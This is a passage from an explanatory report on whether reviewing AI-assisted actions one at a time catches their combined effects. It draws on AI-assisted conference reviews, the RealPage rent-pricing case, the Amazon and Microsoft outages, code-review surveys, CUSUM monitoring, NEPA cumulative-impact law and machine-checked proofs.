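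The study's more useful finding is that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR contained less discussion of originality than unassisted ones. This could greatly affect which research a field rewards, even if each review is reasonable. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the unassisted reviews came from earlier years.

The choice of conference explains another apparent disagreement. Sharma and colleagues found no sign of favouritism in the NeurIPS and ICML data, or among accepted papers at ICLR. NeurIPS and ICML release few rejected papers, so their data contain few of the weak papers on which AI-assisted reviews are lenient.

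The best-supported result is that AI-assisted reviews are slightly more lenient toward weak papers. Two studies found AI-assisted reviews more generous, but both used data from ICLR 2024, so they aren't independent. Nobody knows how much of the leniency the AI caused.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how some conferences have started using AI reviews officially since these reviews were written, including in a large pilot at AAAI-26. Such a conference could assign AI help at random, which would settle the question of cause.

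### Rents that managers could accept or reject

A conference can at least look at all its reviewers' decisions, but the managers who approved rents suggested by RealPage's software worked for competing landlords. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend a rent for each apartment every day. The programs calculate these rents from data on leases and occupancy, including confidential data from competing landlords, and are not language models.

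Property managers could accept or reject each recommendation, so in principle each one was reviewed. The US government's complaint, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that RealPage made accepting easy and declining slow. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage also encouraged landlords to turn on automatic acceptance, and its pricing advisers monitored whether landlords complied. Nobody reviews recommendations that are accepted automatically, so their effect on rents isn't evidence about competent review.

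The complaint alleges that a "significant number" of landlords in effect let RealPage set their rents through such settings. Even an exact acceptance rate would be hard to interpret. In an exchange the complaint quotes, RealPage told a landlord that competitors' data could justify a $50 increase instead of a $10 one. A manager who had planned a $10 increase, saw the $50 recommendation and chose $40 would count as rejecting it, but the rent would still be $30 higher than planned.

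### What the software did to rents

Software like this can help a landlord respond faster to the market, raising rents when demand is strong and lowering them when it is weak. It can also raise rents by leading landlords to charge what is best for them as a group, as if they had stopped competing.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tried to separate these effects using data on US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used pricing software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The recession result is strong evidence of faster response to the market, because coordinated landlords would have kept rents up.

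It also fits poorly with the complaint's claim that software discouraged price cuts in bad times. But relatively few landlords used such software in 2008, so there would have been little to coordinate.

The evidence for coordination comes from comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the software only helped landlords respond faster to market conditions, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction. Buildings that used a rival program made no significant difference. Since rising costs could produce a similar pattern, Calder-Wang and Kim also modelled how renters in ten cities choose apartments, and tested whether rents fitted landlords maximising their profits individually or jointly. Before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017, joint maximisation fitted better among users of the same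 software, but not across the two programs. After the purchase, the test was inconclusive.

Researchers estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment in 2019, across 4.2 million apartments. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to about $1.26 billion.

White House economists (2024) also estimated the effect of coordination alone and got a larger figure. They put it at $70 a month for each apartment in a building that used such software, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. A PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol gives a reason to expect a small effect. Apartment buildings are usually nearly full, so landlords have little room for tenants who leave more expensive rivals,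 which leaves less competition for coordination to remove.

All these figures depend on models of what rents would otherwise have been. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are still investigating whether the increases reflect coordination at all, because sharing information can change prices even when landlords don't collude.

#### Why managers might not have resisted

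In a laboratory experiment, people who could reject a colluding program's prices undermined it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants act as firms in two-seller markets. Some set prices themselves, some could delegate pricing to the program, and some received its recommendations and could override them. If both sellers charged the program's target price of 4, each earned 120 points a round. A seller who undercut the other by charging 3 earned 180, though the program then punished this with a very low price.

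Between 45% and 86% of participants chose to use the program, depending on the group and the game, and more used it when they could override it. But some participants kept undercutting, and others stopped using the program. By the last of the five games, prices were lower in both groups with access to the program than in the group without it.

In this experiment, the right to reject individual recommendations improved the combined outcome for customers, because each rejection was profitable for whoever made it. A property manager had less to gain from rejecting a recommended rent. Undercutting competitors in the experiment won the whole market at once, whereas cutting the rent in a nearly full building mostly reduces income. The manager may also have had to explain the decision to one of RealPage's advisers.

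### How the US case ended

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords to the case. In November 2025 it filed a proposed settlement that would bar RealPage from passing sensitive data between competing landlords and require it to make sure its software's features don't align their prices. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, and that the deal needed a judge's approval.

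In a separate private case, a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some of the litigation continues, and several states maintain that the federal deal doesn't end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the city's case (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The settlements therefore don't establish whether the software broke the law, and Calder-Wang and Kim don't claim to either.

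### An outcome that somebody wanted

With rents, RealPage was selling the alleged combined effect, whereas there is no sign that anyone wanted AI to help weak papers into conferences. The complaint quotes the company's statement that "a rising tide raises all ships", and an executive who said that landlords using the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Someone who approves a $25 increase on one apartment may see only that apartment while carrying out another company's plan for the whole market.

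Some landlords apparently understood this. One, discussing a different RealPage product, liked that it used other subscribers' data to suggest rents and called it "classic price fixing". So the managers who approved individual rents may not have seen the outcome, but their employers or the vendor did.

The effect also crossed company boundaries, so it is harder to find than the furniture firm's returns policy. One system advising many landlords can move their rents together, much as a shared model can give many decisions the same error. A landlord who added up a year of approved rents would have seen higher income, the reason for buying the software. The harm to renters showed up only in data from many landlords. RealPage collected such data every day, but Calder-Wang and Kim had to work out who used the software from old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles.

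## Incident reports, interviews and surveys

The lawsuit against RealPage made some of the company's internal messages public. Outsiders rarely learn that much about how a firm's small decisions combine. They usually have to rely on what the firm says after something goes wrong and on what its staff tell researchers.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

On 5 March 2026, customers of Amazon's online shop couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. It was one of four serious incidents on the site within a week, as Roytburg reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). At the time, Amazon said "a software code deployment" had caused the outage, according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026). Engineers discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March.

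A briefing note for that meeting, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes a related contributing factor from the note: "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established." The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note, reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

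Amazon replied in a blog post that the reporting was inaccurate and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of it. According to Amazon, only one incident involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

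| | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | A trend going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One week's outages of the shopping site and app |
| Role of AI | AI-assisted changes were one of several factors | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Link between incidents | They shared some features | They were "separate, unrelated operational issues" |
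| Approval rule | Senior engineers would sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | Amazon introduced no such rule |
| The meeting | A mandatory "deep dive" | A routine weekly review |

Most of these statements can be true together. The note described a pattern over several months, while Amazon gave a cause for each of one week's incidents. The accounts conflict more directly over the approval rule, but they could both be true if Treadwell planned a rule that Amazon then dropped.

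Incidents with separate causes can still share a common factor. Suppose a retailer has one serious incident per 10,000 changes, and AI tools raise its output from 100,000 changes a year to 140,000. At that rate, it will have about 14 incidents a year instead of 10. Investigators may correctly trace each one to a wrong setting or an overloaded database. No report will mention AI, and nobody could tell which four incidents were the extra ones.

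The pattern in the note could equally result from how often engineers use AI. If they use it for most of their changes, most incidents will involve AI-assisted changes even if the tools do no harm.

To tell whether AI-assisted changes at Amazon set off more than their share of incidents, investigators would need a list of all incidents since the third quarter, a record of which ones began with an AI-assisted change, and the share of all changes that were AI-assisted. If eight of 20 incidents began with AI-assisted changes and AI helped with 40% of all changes, those changes set off incidents at the same rate as the others. If AI helped with only 10%, their rate was six times as high. Investigators would still have to compare changes of similar risk and check whether the total number of changes had risen. They would also need to define which changes count, because a change made on an AI tool's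 advice is AI-assisted even if AI wrote none of the code. Amazon presumably has most of these records.

The deleted reference settles little. An editor might have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

By Amazon's account, the wiki incident looks more like a failure of individual review than drift. An engineer with an hour to check might well have noticed that the page was out of date. But the broader impact depended on how Amazon had connected its systems, and an engineer had little reason to examine that when deciding whether to follow one piece of advice. Amazon gave a similar explanation for an earlier incident at AWS, its cloud business. It blamed a misconfigured role, said that any developer tool could have led to the same problem, and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. More review of individual actions may well prevent another wrong setting,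 but it wouldn't show reviewers how the effects of many actions were adding up.

### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

Microsoft's email service and many of its other online services failed for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft insisted that AI hadn't caused the failure, according to the headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. A developer may still have had AI help with the faulty code, but Microsoft's denial makes the outage a useful comparison.

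According to Microsoft's preliminary account, summarised in Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), the failure came from an update that Microsoft shipped in July for its gateways, the servers through which users reach Microsoft 365. Under certain loads, the update made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder. Testers could reasonably expect a weaker machine to be the harder test. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

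On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, traffic from the Teams messaging service moved onto the same gateways, and North America reached its busiest hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says that these conditions, even together, were within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the remaining fifth had received all the same traffic, each server would have had five times its usual share.

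Engineers couldn't use their normal tools to reverse the change quickly because it was several months old. They had to write a new update that undid it.

The fault was in a single update, and reversing that update removed it, so this wasn't drift. But like the furniture firm's two edits about order numbers, the July update was harmless until other conditions changed, so anyone who counted faults in September would have recorded it as a success.

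The outage also makes it harder to blame Amazon's AI tools on the evidence of its bad week alone, because large companies have serious outages without such tools. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), Woodruff argues that if careful engineers can miss such a fault for three months, teams that produce code faster than they can read it will probably miss more. Woodruff assumes that people wrote and reviewed the failed code without AI, but Microsoft's published explanation doesn't establish this. Woodruff also concedes that nobody can point to one outage caused by AI-written code.

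Woodruff also cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages at four large cloud and network companies since 2020. Of these, 19 were in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year before that. The increase could come from AI-assisted changes, growth in the services, or more thorough recording of recent outages.

Official explanations can change as well. In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, but in the final report, five days later, it blamed planned maintenance. Amazon's blog post is much shorter than either report and gives outsiders less to check.

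### What reviewers say about their work

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed unusually many pull requests. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's other reviewers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses from about 9% of the people they emailed. Each person saw only some of the questions, so most comparisons with the time before AI-assisted coding are based on 240 to 320 answers each.

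| Change since AI-assisted coding began | Agreed, or said more | Disagreed, or said less |
|---|---|---|
| Review focuses more on design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| More effort goes into checking that a change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
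| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Review is less useful for maintaining an understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

The last difference could easily be chance, but the others are statistically significant.

Interviewees gave two reasons why reviewers now focus more on design and intent. AI tools catch many small errors, which frees reviewers to think about larger questions. Reviewers also have too much to read and must choose what to focus on. One developer said that authors used to earn lighter scrutiny by writing reliable code, but that every pull request now needs as much checking as an intern's.

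A reviewer who thinks about intent asks a wider question than one who looks for a wrong condition, but the question usually still concerns one pull request. At the furniture firm, such a reviewer would still have approved the order-number edit. Some interviewees described trouble with combinations of changes. One said that code now changes so fast that it is very difficult to know how the parts depend on each other. Another's team had several interdependent pull requests open at once, so nobody could tell what merging any one of them would do.

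#### AI review and keeping up

Eighty-two percent of respondents had used AI to help them review, and most of the people asked about its effects thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But Newman and colleagues found no link between more AI and less difficulty keeping up on any of the four measures of AI use and exposure they tested. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't.

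This doesn't mean that AI review slows people down. Newman and colleagues think overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it, and one interviewee had written a review agent for that reason. A tool could save its users an hour a day and still leave them busier than colleagues who never needed it. To measure the tool's effect, the company would have to give it to some overloaded reviewers and not to others.

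#### When interviews and survey disagree

Interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept coming back, because an author's AI agent doesn't retain feedback from past reviews. But in the survey, 24% of respondents saw repeated mistakes more often than before and 32% saw them less often. Interviewees also described authors who ignored their comments, but survey respondents, on balance, again reported seeing this less often than before.

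The interviewees may have had a harder job, because they had heavy review loads and many worked in a repository with a lot of old code, which AI tools handle less well. Interviews are good for learning how a problem arises, but a researcher who had stopped after these 24 interviews would have concluded that repeated mistakes were becoming more common across the company.

Reviewers who feel strongly about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, and people may misremember how they worked before. Even so, the reports of overload agree with the longer review times measured at other firms.

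### A theory built from 3,100 opinions

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public debate because records of pull requests had given ambiguous answers. In their own sample from GitHub, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent for the change. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

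They therefore collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and sampled 3,100 that discussed code review. AI models attached short labels to passages. One model read neutrally, another looked for ways AI might weaken review, and a third looked for ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers then built, largely by hand, a causal theory with 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, and 67 relationships between them.

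The theory's main claim is that a team decides during review what a coding agent does to its software. AI can make the software better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. This fits the case of Naur's compiler, whose design survived while people who knew it reviewed the proposals. The theory also implies that the average effect of AI on code may hide gains in some teams and losses in others.

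However, this is a theory of what practitioners believe. Agarwal and colleagues present it for others to test, and they warn that their sources over-represent early adopters and include vendor advocacy and possibly AI-written text. The large sample adds less information than its size suggests, because people who write about code review read each other's work. By the formula for correlated votes, 3,100 opinions with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten independent ones. That would matter a great deal for estimating how common a problem is, but it matters less here because a useful explanation needs to appear only once for researchers to find and test it.

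### Cognitive debt

One worry is that developers stop building the understanding that review used to require. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey calls the result cognitive debt, a growing gap between a program's structure and its team's shared understanding of how the program works, why it works that way, and how to change it. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is in people, so a team can have a lot of it even when its code is tidy. The idea is close to Naur's "theory" of a program, with the addition that a team's understanding can fall behind gradually while the program still works.

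Storey describes a student team that could no longer change its own program, and several experienced developers have since reported getting lost in their own projects. These accounts make the problem easy to recognise but don't establish its cause. If the students accepted code without reading it, careless review would explain their trouble just as well as an accumulation of changes they had understood would.

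Some of Storey's readers objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering, and that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle but argues that incentives have changed. AI makes new structure so easy to add that a program can change faster than its team can absorb, even if the team is disciplined. Teams would then have to slow down on purpose, or put some of the time they save into tests that record intent and documents that people actually use.

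Newman and colleagues' survey offers only weak support for a general loss of understanding. Respondents were nearly evenly split on whether review had become less useful for maintaining their knowledge of the codebase. But they were judging the usefulness of review rather than how well they knew the program, and people may not notice when they stop understanding something.

### The LeadDev survey

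A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, comes closer to measuring whether reviewers can judge a change's effect on the whole system. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (2026) that only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how far a failure would spread.

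Among the same respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand a change's intent without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Many of these teams therefore don't fully understand the individual changes either, so the survey can't separate the effects of accumulation from those of shallow review.

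The survey had a small sample of 377 people in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished. Chance could move the 18% by about four points either way, but the choice of questions and respondents could matter more. CodeRabbit benefits if managers believe that human reviewers can't cope. The survey has no figure from before AI tools, and in 2013 reviewers at Microsoft already named understanding a change as their main difficulty, so the 18% may describe a long-standing weakness of code review.

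Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for a change that one AI agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. Forty-eight percent named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. Neither answer makes anyone responsible for the combined effect of many such changes.

### How people notice a pattern

In several of these accounts, people noticed a problem because their work made them look at more than one change. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. Amazon's note covered several months of incidents. The student team found its problem when it had to change the program again.

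Others noticed problems only afterwards. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team realised only after merging it.

Such accounts can't show how often drift happens, because they leave out the cases nobody noticed. If interviewed in December, the furniture firm's reviewers would have described 40 sensible edits and perhaps complained about the workload, but none would have mentioned the lost returns.

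Developers also mostly favour remedies that apply to single pull requests. Newman and colleagues asked respondents which of 14 measures they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The most popular measure, which 27% put in their top two, was having authors review their own work before submitting it. The measure that comes closest to an aggregate check, having management measure and prioritise code quality, was in the top two for 10%.

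## Evidence on checks that look at the whole

An *aggregate check* examines many actions together or their accumulated result. Little direct evidence shows how well such checks work when AI drafts the actions, so the best guide is their record in factories, benefits offices, environmental law and software verification.

### A running total of small errors

To use the pooled test on compensation offers, somebody has to decide when to start and how many offers to collect. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that runs continuously, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). The furniture firm could use it to catch stingy offers:

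1. For each offer, work out how far it falls below the right amount. A generous offer counts as a negative shortfall.
2. Subtract an allowance of 50p, half the £1 tilt that the firm wants to catch.
3. Add the result to a running total.
4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. If the total passes £350, raise an alarm and investigate.

Suppose the first four offers are £12 too low, £5 too generous, £8 too low and £20 too generous. With the 50p allowance subtracted each time, the total goes to £11.50, £6 and £13.50, and then to zero, because it would otherwise be −£7. Without the reset, a run of generous offers could push the total so far below zero that it hid a later shift towards low ones. The allowance pulls the total down by 50p per offer when offers are right on average, but the total still climbs by about 50p per offer when they average £1 too low.

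The offers have a standard deviation of £10, so in those units the tilt is 0.1, the allowance 0.05 and the threshold 35. A standard approximation gives the average number of actions before an alarm as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the tilt minus the allowance and b is the threshold plus 1.166. With no tilt, Δ is −0.05 and a false alarm comes about every 6,500 offers, or a little under two years at this firm. With the £1 tilt, Δ is +0.05 and the alarm comes after about 530 offers, which takes just under eight weeks.

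Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean contrast CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which tests each observation by itself and so ignores recent history. A rule applied to single offers, with equally rare false alarms, would take about 4,500 offers to flag the same tilt.

These figures are averages, and actual waiting times varied widely in a simulated example from SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software. Smaller tilts also take longer to find. With the same settings, finding a 50p tilt would take about 1,300 offers. A firm that ran 20 unrelated charts on its offers would get a false alarm about every 325 offers, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

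Statisticians later applied a method closely related to CUSUM to the records of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than twenty years. Other doctors had countersigned many of the cremation forms one at a time. The statisticians found that a running check on death rates could have raised an alarm more than a decade before Shipman's arrest in 1998. But when researchers tried the method on other doctors, they found that one with an even higher death rate looked after many elderly people at the end of their lives. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate why the death rate is high.

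Like the pooled test, CUSUM needs an independent figure for the right amount. If the firm used the average of last quarter's offers instead, a system that had always been £1 too low would show no shortfall. CUSUM also can't detect a skewed selection among good options unless somebody records the selection's effect.

### Comparison with a fixed baseline

Structural tests check how a program is organised. A tool reads the code, lists which parts use which others, and compares the list with rules the designers wrote. The furniture firm's rule that only the stock module may read the stock table would be one line in such a test. The test runs on each proposed change, but it examines the whole program as it would be after the change. It applies the same written rule however many exceptions colleagues accepted last month.

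In an early version of the idea, from Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan in 1995, an engineer drew a map of a program's main parts and the expected links between them. A tool then marked which links were in both the map and the code, which were only in the code, and which were only in the map. An engineer at Microsoft used it on the spreadsheet program Excel, which had more than a million lines of code, and kept correcting the map as mismatches turned up. A mismatch can therefore mean that the program has drifted from its design or that people misunderstood the design.

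Teams that add structural tests to an old program usually find many violations at once. ArchUnit, a testing tool for Java, lets them "freeze" the existing violations so that only new ones fail the test. This is practical because few teams can stop work to fix everything. But it also makes the current program the baseline, and a team that freezes again whenever the test blocks a change will have the moving baseline it was trying to avoid.

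A tool can't read a policy's structure as easily, but the firm can replay old cases. In January it could set aside 200 legitimate returns that had succeeded, then run them through the current rules each month. After ten of the 40 edits, about 19 of the 200 would fail. Nobody would need to guess the effect of any single edit, and the test would also catch edits that do harm only in combination, as long as the sample included customers without accounts.

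The old cases will become less relevant as the firm sells new products, so it has to add new ones. It also has to decide when a change in the results is deliberate. Suppose the board allows a 5% drop in successful returns each year and resets the baseline every January. After five years, 23% of the returns that would once have succeeded will fail, and the board will have approved each year's drop.

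### What the Appeals Council found in its own files

People whose claims for disability benefits are rejected by the US Social Security Administration can appeal to the agency's administrative law judges, then to its Appeals Council, and then to a federal court. In *A Government Success Story*, Ray and Lubbers (2015) describe how the Council began to use its reviews as data. Ray was a senior Council official who helped design the system, so this is an insider's account.

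For years the Council corrected faulty decisions by sending them back one at a time. Its members could see that the reasons for sending decisions back hardly changed from year to year, but they had only anecdotes to show the agency's policymakers. The agency also had reviewers check small random samples of decisions to judge whether each outcome was appropriate. Neither the resulting reports nor quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did much to improve decisions.

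In 2008 the Council started recording what was wrong with each decision in a standard format. Staff had mapped the agency's rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. They used the tree to develop more than 500 questions about whether a decision had followed a permitted path. A reviewer answers only the questions that apply. Starting in fiscal year 2011, a new division also drew random samples of 3,500 to 7,100 decisions a year that nobody had appealed. When the data showed something odd, attorneys studied 60 or more of the relevant cases together. They generally did not change the decisions and used the findings for training or policy.

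Colour-coded charts of errors by type brought the clearest gain. These sometimes showed that nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, which suggested that the policy was unclear. A reviewer who saw only one file would have noticed a judge's mistake and sent the case back, and the next judge would have made the same mistake.

| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the Council's rulings that sent a case back to a judge | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
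| Cases that courts sent back, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

The figures in the first row could have fallen because decisions improved or because the Council became less strict. The courts are more independent, and the rate at which they returned cases fell by a quarter over three years, then rose most of the way back in one year. That measure is also rough, because it divides the cases returned in a year by the new cases filed that year, and courts often take more than a year to decide a case.

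Ray and Lubbers also cite the agency's inspector general, who found that fewer judges had extreme award rates and that the share of decisions with quality problems fell from 66% to 28% between 2010 and 2013. But the agency had also cut some judges' caseloads, and there was no comparison group. There is good evidence that the Council found patterns it could not demonstrate before, but only suggestive evidence that finding them improved decisions.

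The choice of sample may itself have biased judges toward denying benefits. Up to 2015, the new division mostly sampled awards of benefits and had not yet sampled denials that nobody appealed. It had good reason to start with awards, because people who win don't complain. But judges could learn from this feedback that awarding benefits attracts scrutiny, and the share of hearing decisions that denied benefits did rise over the period. The figures don't show that the sampling caused the rise.

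The furniture firm could copy the method with little effort. If its reviewers had been required to record whether each edit made returns easier, harder or neither, they would have written "harder" 40 times. They wouldn't have needed to estimate how much harder, which reviewers are bad at.

### A legal duty to add things up

Odum wanted somebody to consider the whole coastline before officials approved the next small development. US law made a version of this compulsory. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations telling agencies to count a project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions. It noted that cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively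 significant actions".

A duty of this kind gives people a reason to split up projects, because a small project may need only a short assessment. The regulations therefore said that nobody could avoid a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts, but agencies still tried to.

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service had assessed a logging road in Idaho without considering the timber sales that were the reason for building it. An appeals court ruled that the agency had to study the road and the sales together, because neither made sense without the other. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), another appeals court found that the federal energy regulator had wrongly reviewed one pipeline upgrade separately from three others on the same line.

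These plaintiffs had to discover the connection themselves and persuade a court. Even when they won, NEPA required the agency only to study the combined effect and publish the result, not to prevent it. Court rulings also can't show how many acres of marsh or forest this requirement saved, because that depends on what agencies would have approved without it.

Much of the duty has since ended. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Marin Audubon* that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding regulations, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to rescind its regulations (Venable, *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) repealed them from 11 April 2025, and the Council made the repeal final in January 2026.

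Individual agencies still had their own rules, many of them decades old, according to Harvard Law School's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. These rules are changing too. Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Department of the Interior rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations and dropped the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts.

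The Supreme Court separately narrowed the duty in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 in May 2025. Opponents of an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin argued that regulators should have studied the projects it would serve at either end. As Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, the Court held that an agency need not analyse projects that are separate in time or place, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference on such questions. The case was about upstream and downstream effects, but according to an essay published by the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), the same deference seems to extend to agencies' analysis of cumulative effects.

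The statute itself still requires agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of what they propose, so an agency may choose to add up the effects of small actions. But it is now much harder to force an agency to do so.

A firm that adopted its own version would face the same problem of deciding which changes to count together. Suppose it required every edit to the returns policy to include a statement of the combined effect of all edits since January. An employee in a hurry might file the photograph requirement as a warehouse rule, quite possibly in good faith, and the statement would then leave it out.

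### Proofs about finished programs

Software has a stronger kind of check, because a proof can cover every input a program might receive. Such proofs used to be far too expensive for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take years of expert effort. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

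The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small trusted program, checked it. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

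Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote about a billion lines of Rocq for a proof. That is too much for anyone to review, but no one has to, because Rocq's kernel accepts only valid steps. The conclusion therefore holds even if no person understands how the proof reaches it. People need to understand only the statement Claude proved and the assumptions behind it.

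The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries. They assume a model of the processor and of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a single thread of execution. Keles points out that a proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but that the models of the machine and of Linux are still large and need checking. He would like people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

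The larger gap is that proving software handles every input safely does not show that it serves its purpose. A library that reads dates could turn every 3 April into 4 March and never crash. The furniture firm's returns form could handle all inputs safely both before and after its 40 edits, and the same proof would succeed each time. A more ambitious proof would show that every customer with a delivered order can reach a refund by some sequence of entries. An attempt at it would have failed as soon as both order-number edits were in force, and would probably have exposed the clash between them. But somebody has to think of what to prove, and no theorem can settle which returns are legitimate.

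It is also easy to write down the wrong statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51, when the right answer is 45. The system made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

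*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) presents a tool built to catch such mistakes. One AI model translates the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second judges whether the translation matches that requirement. The firm could check its returns policy the same way. Someone who has never read January's aims could describe what December's rules do, and the board could compare that description with what it wanted.

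### AI as the reviewer of the whole

An AI system might be able to keep up with 6,000 code changes even if people can't. It could read the full history and compare every version with the first, repeating this each week. It could also do the four-year job of checking 499,500 pairs of changes for about £5,000, at a penny a pair. If it found all five real clashes and wrongly flagged one harmless pair in a thousand, people would have about 505 reports to read, or about two weeks' work at ten minutes each.

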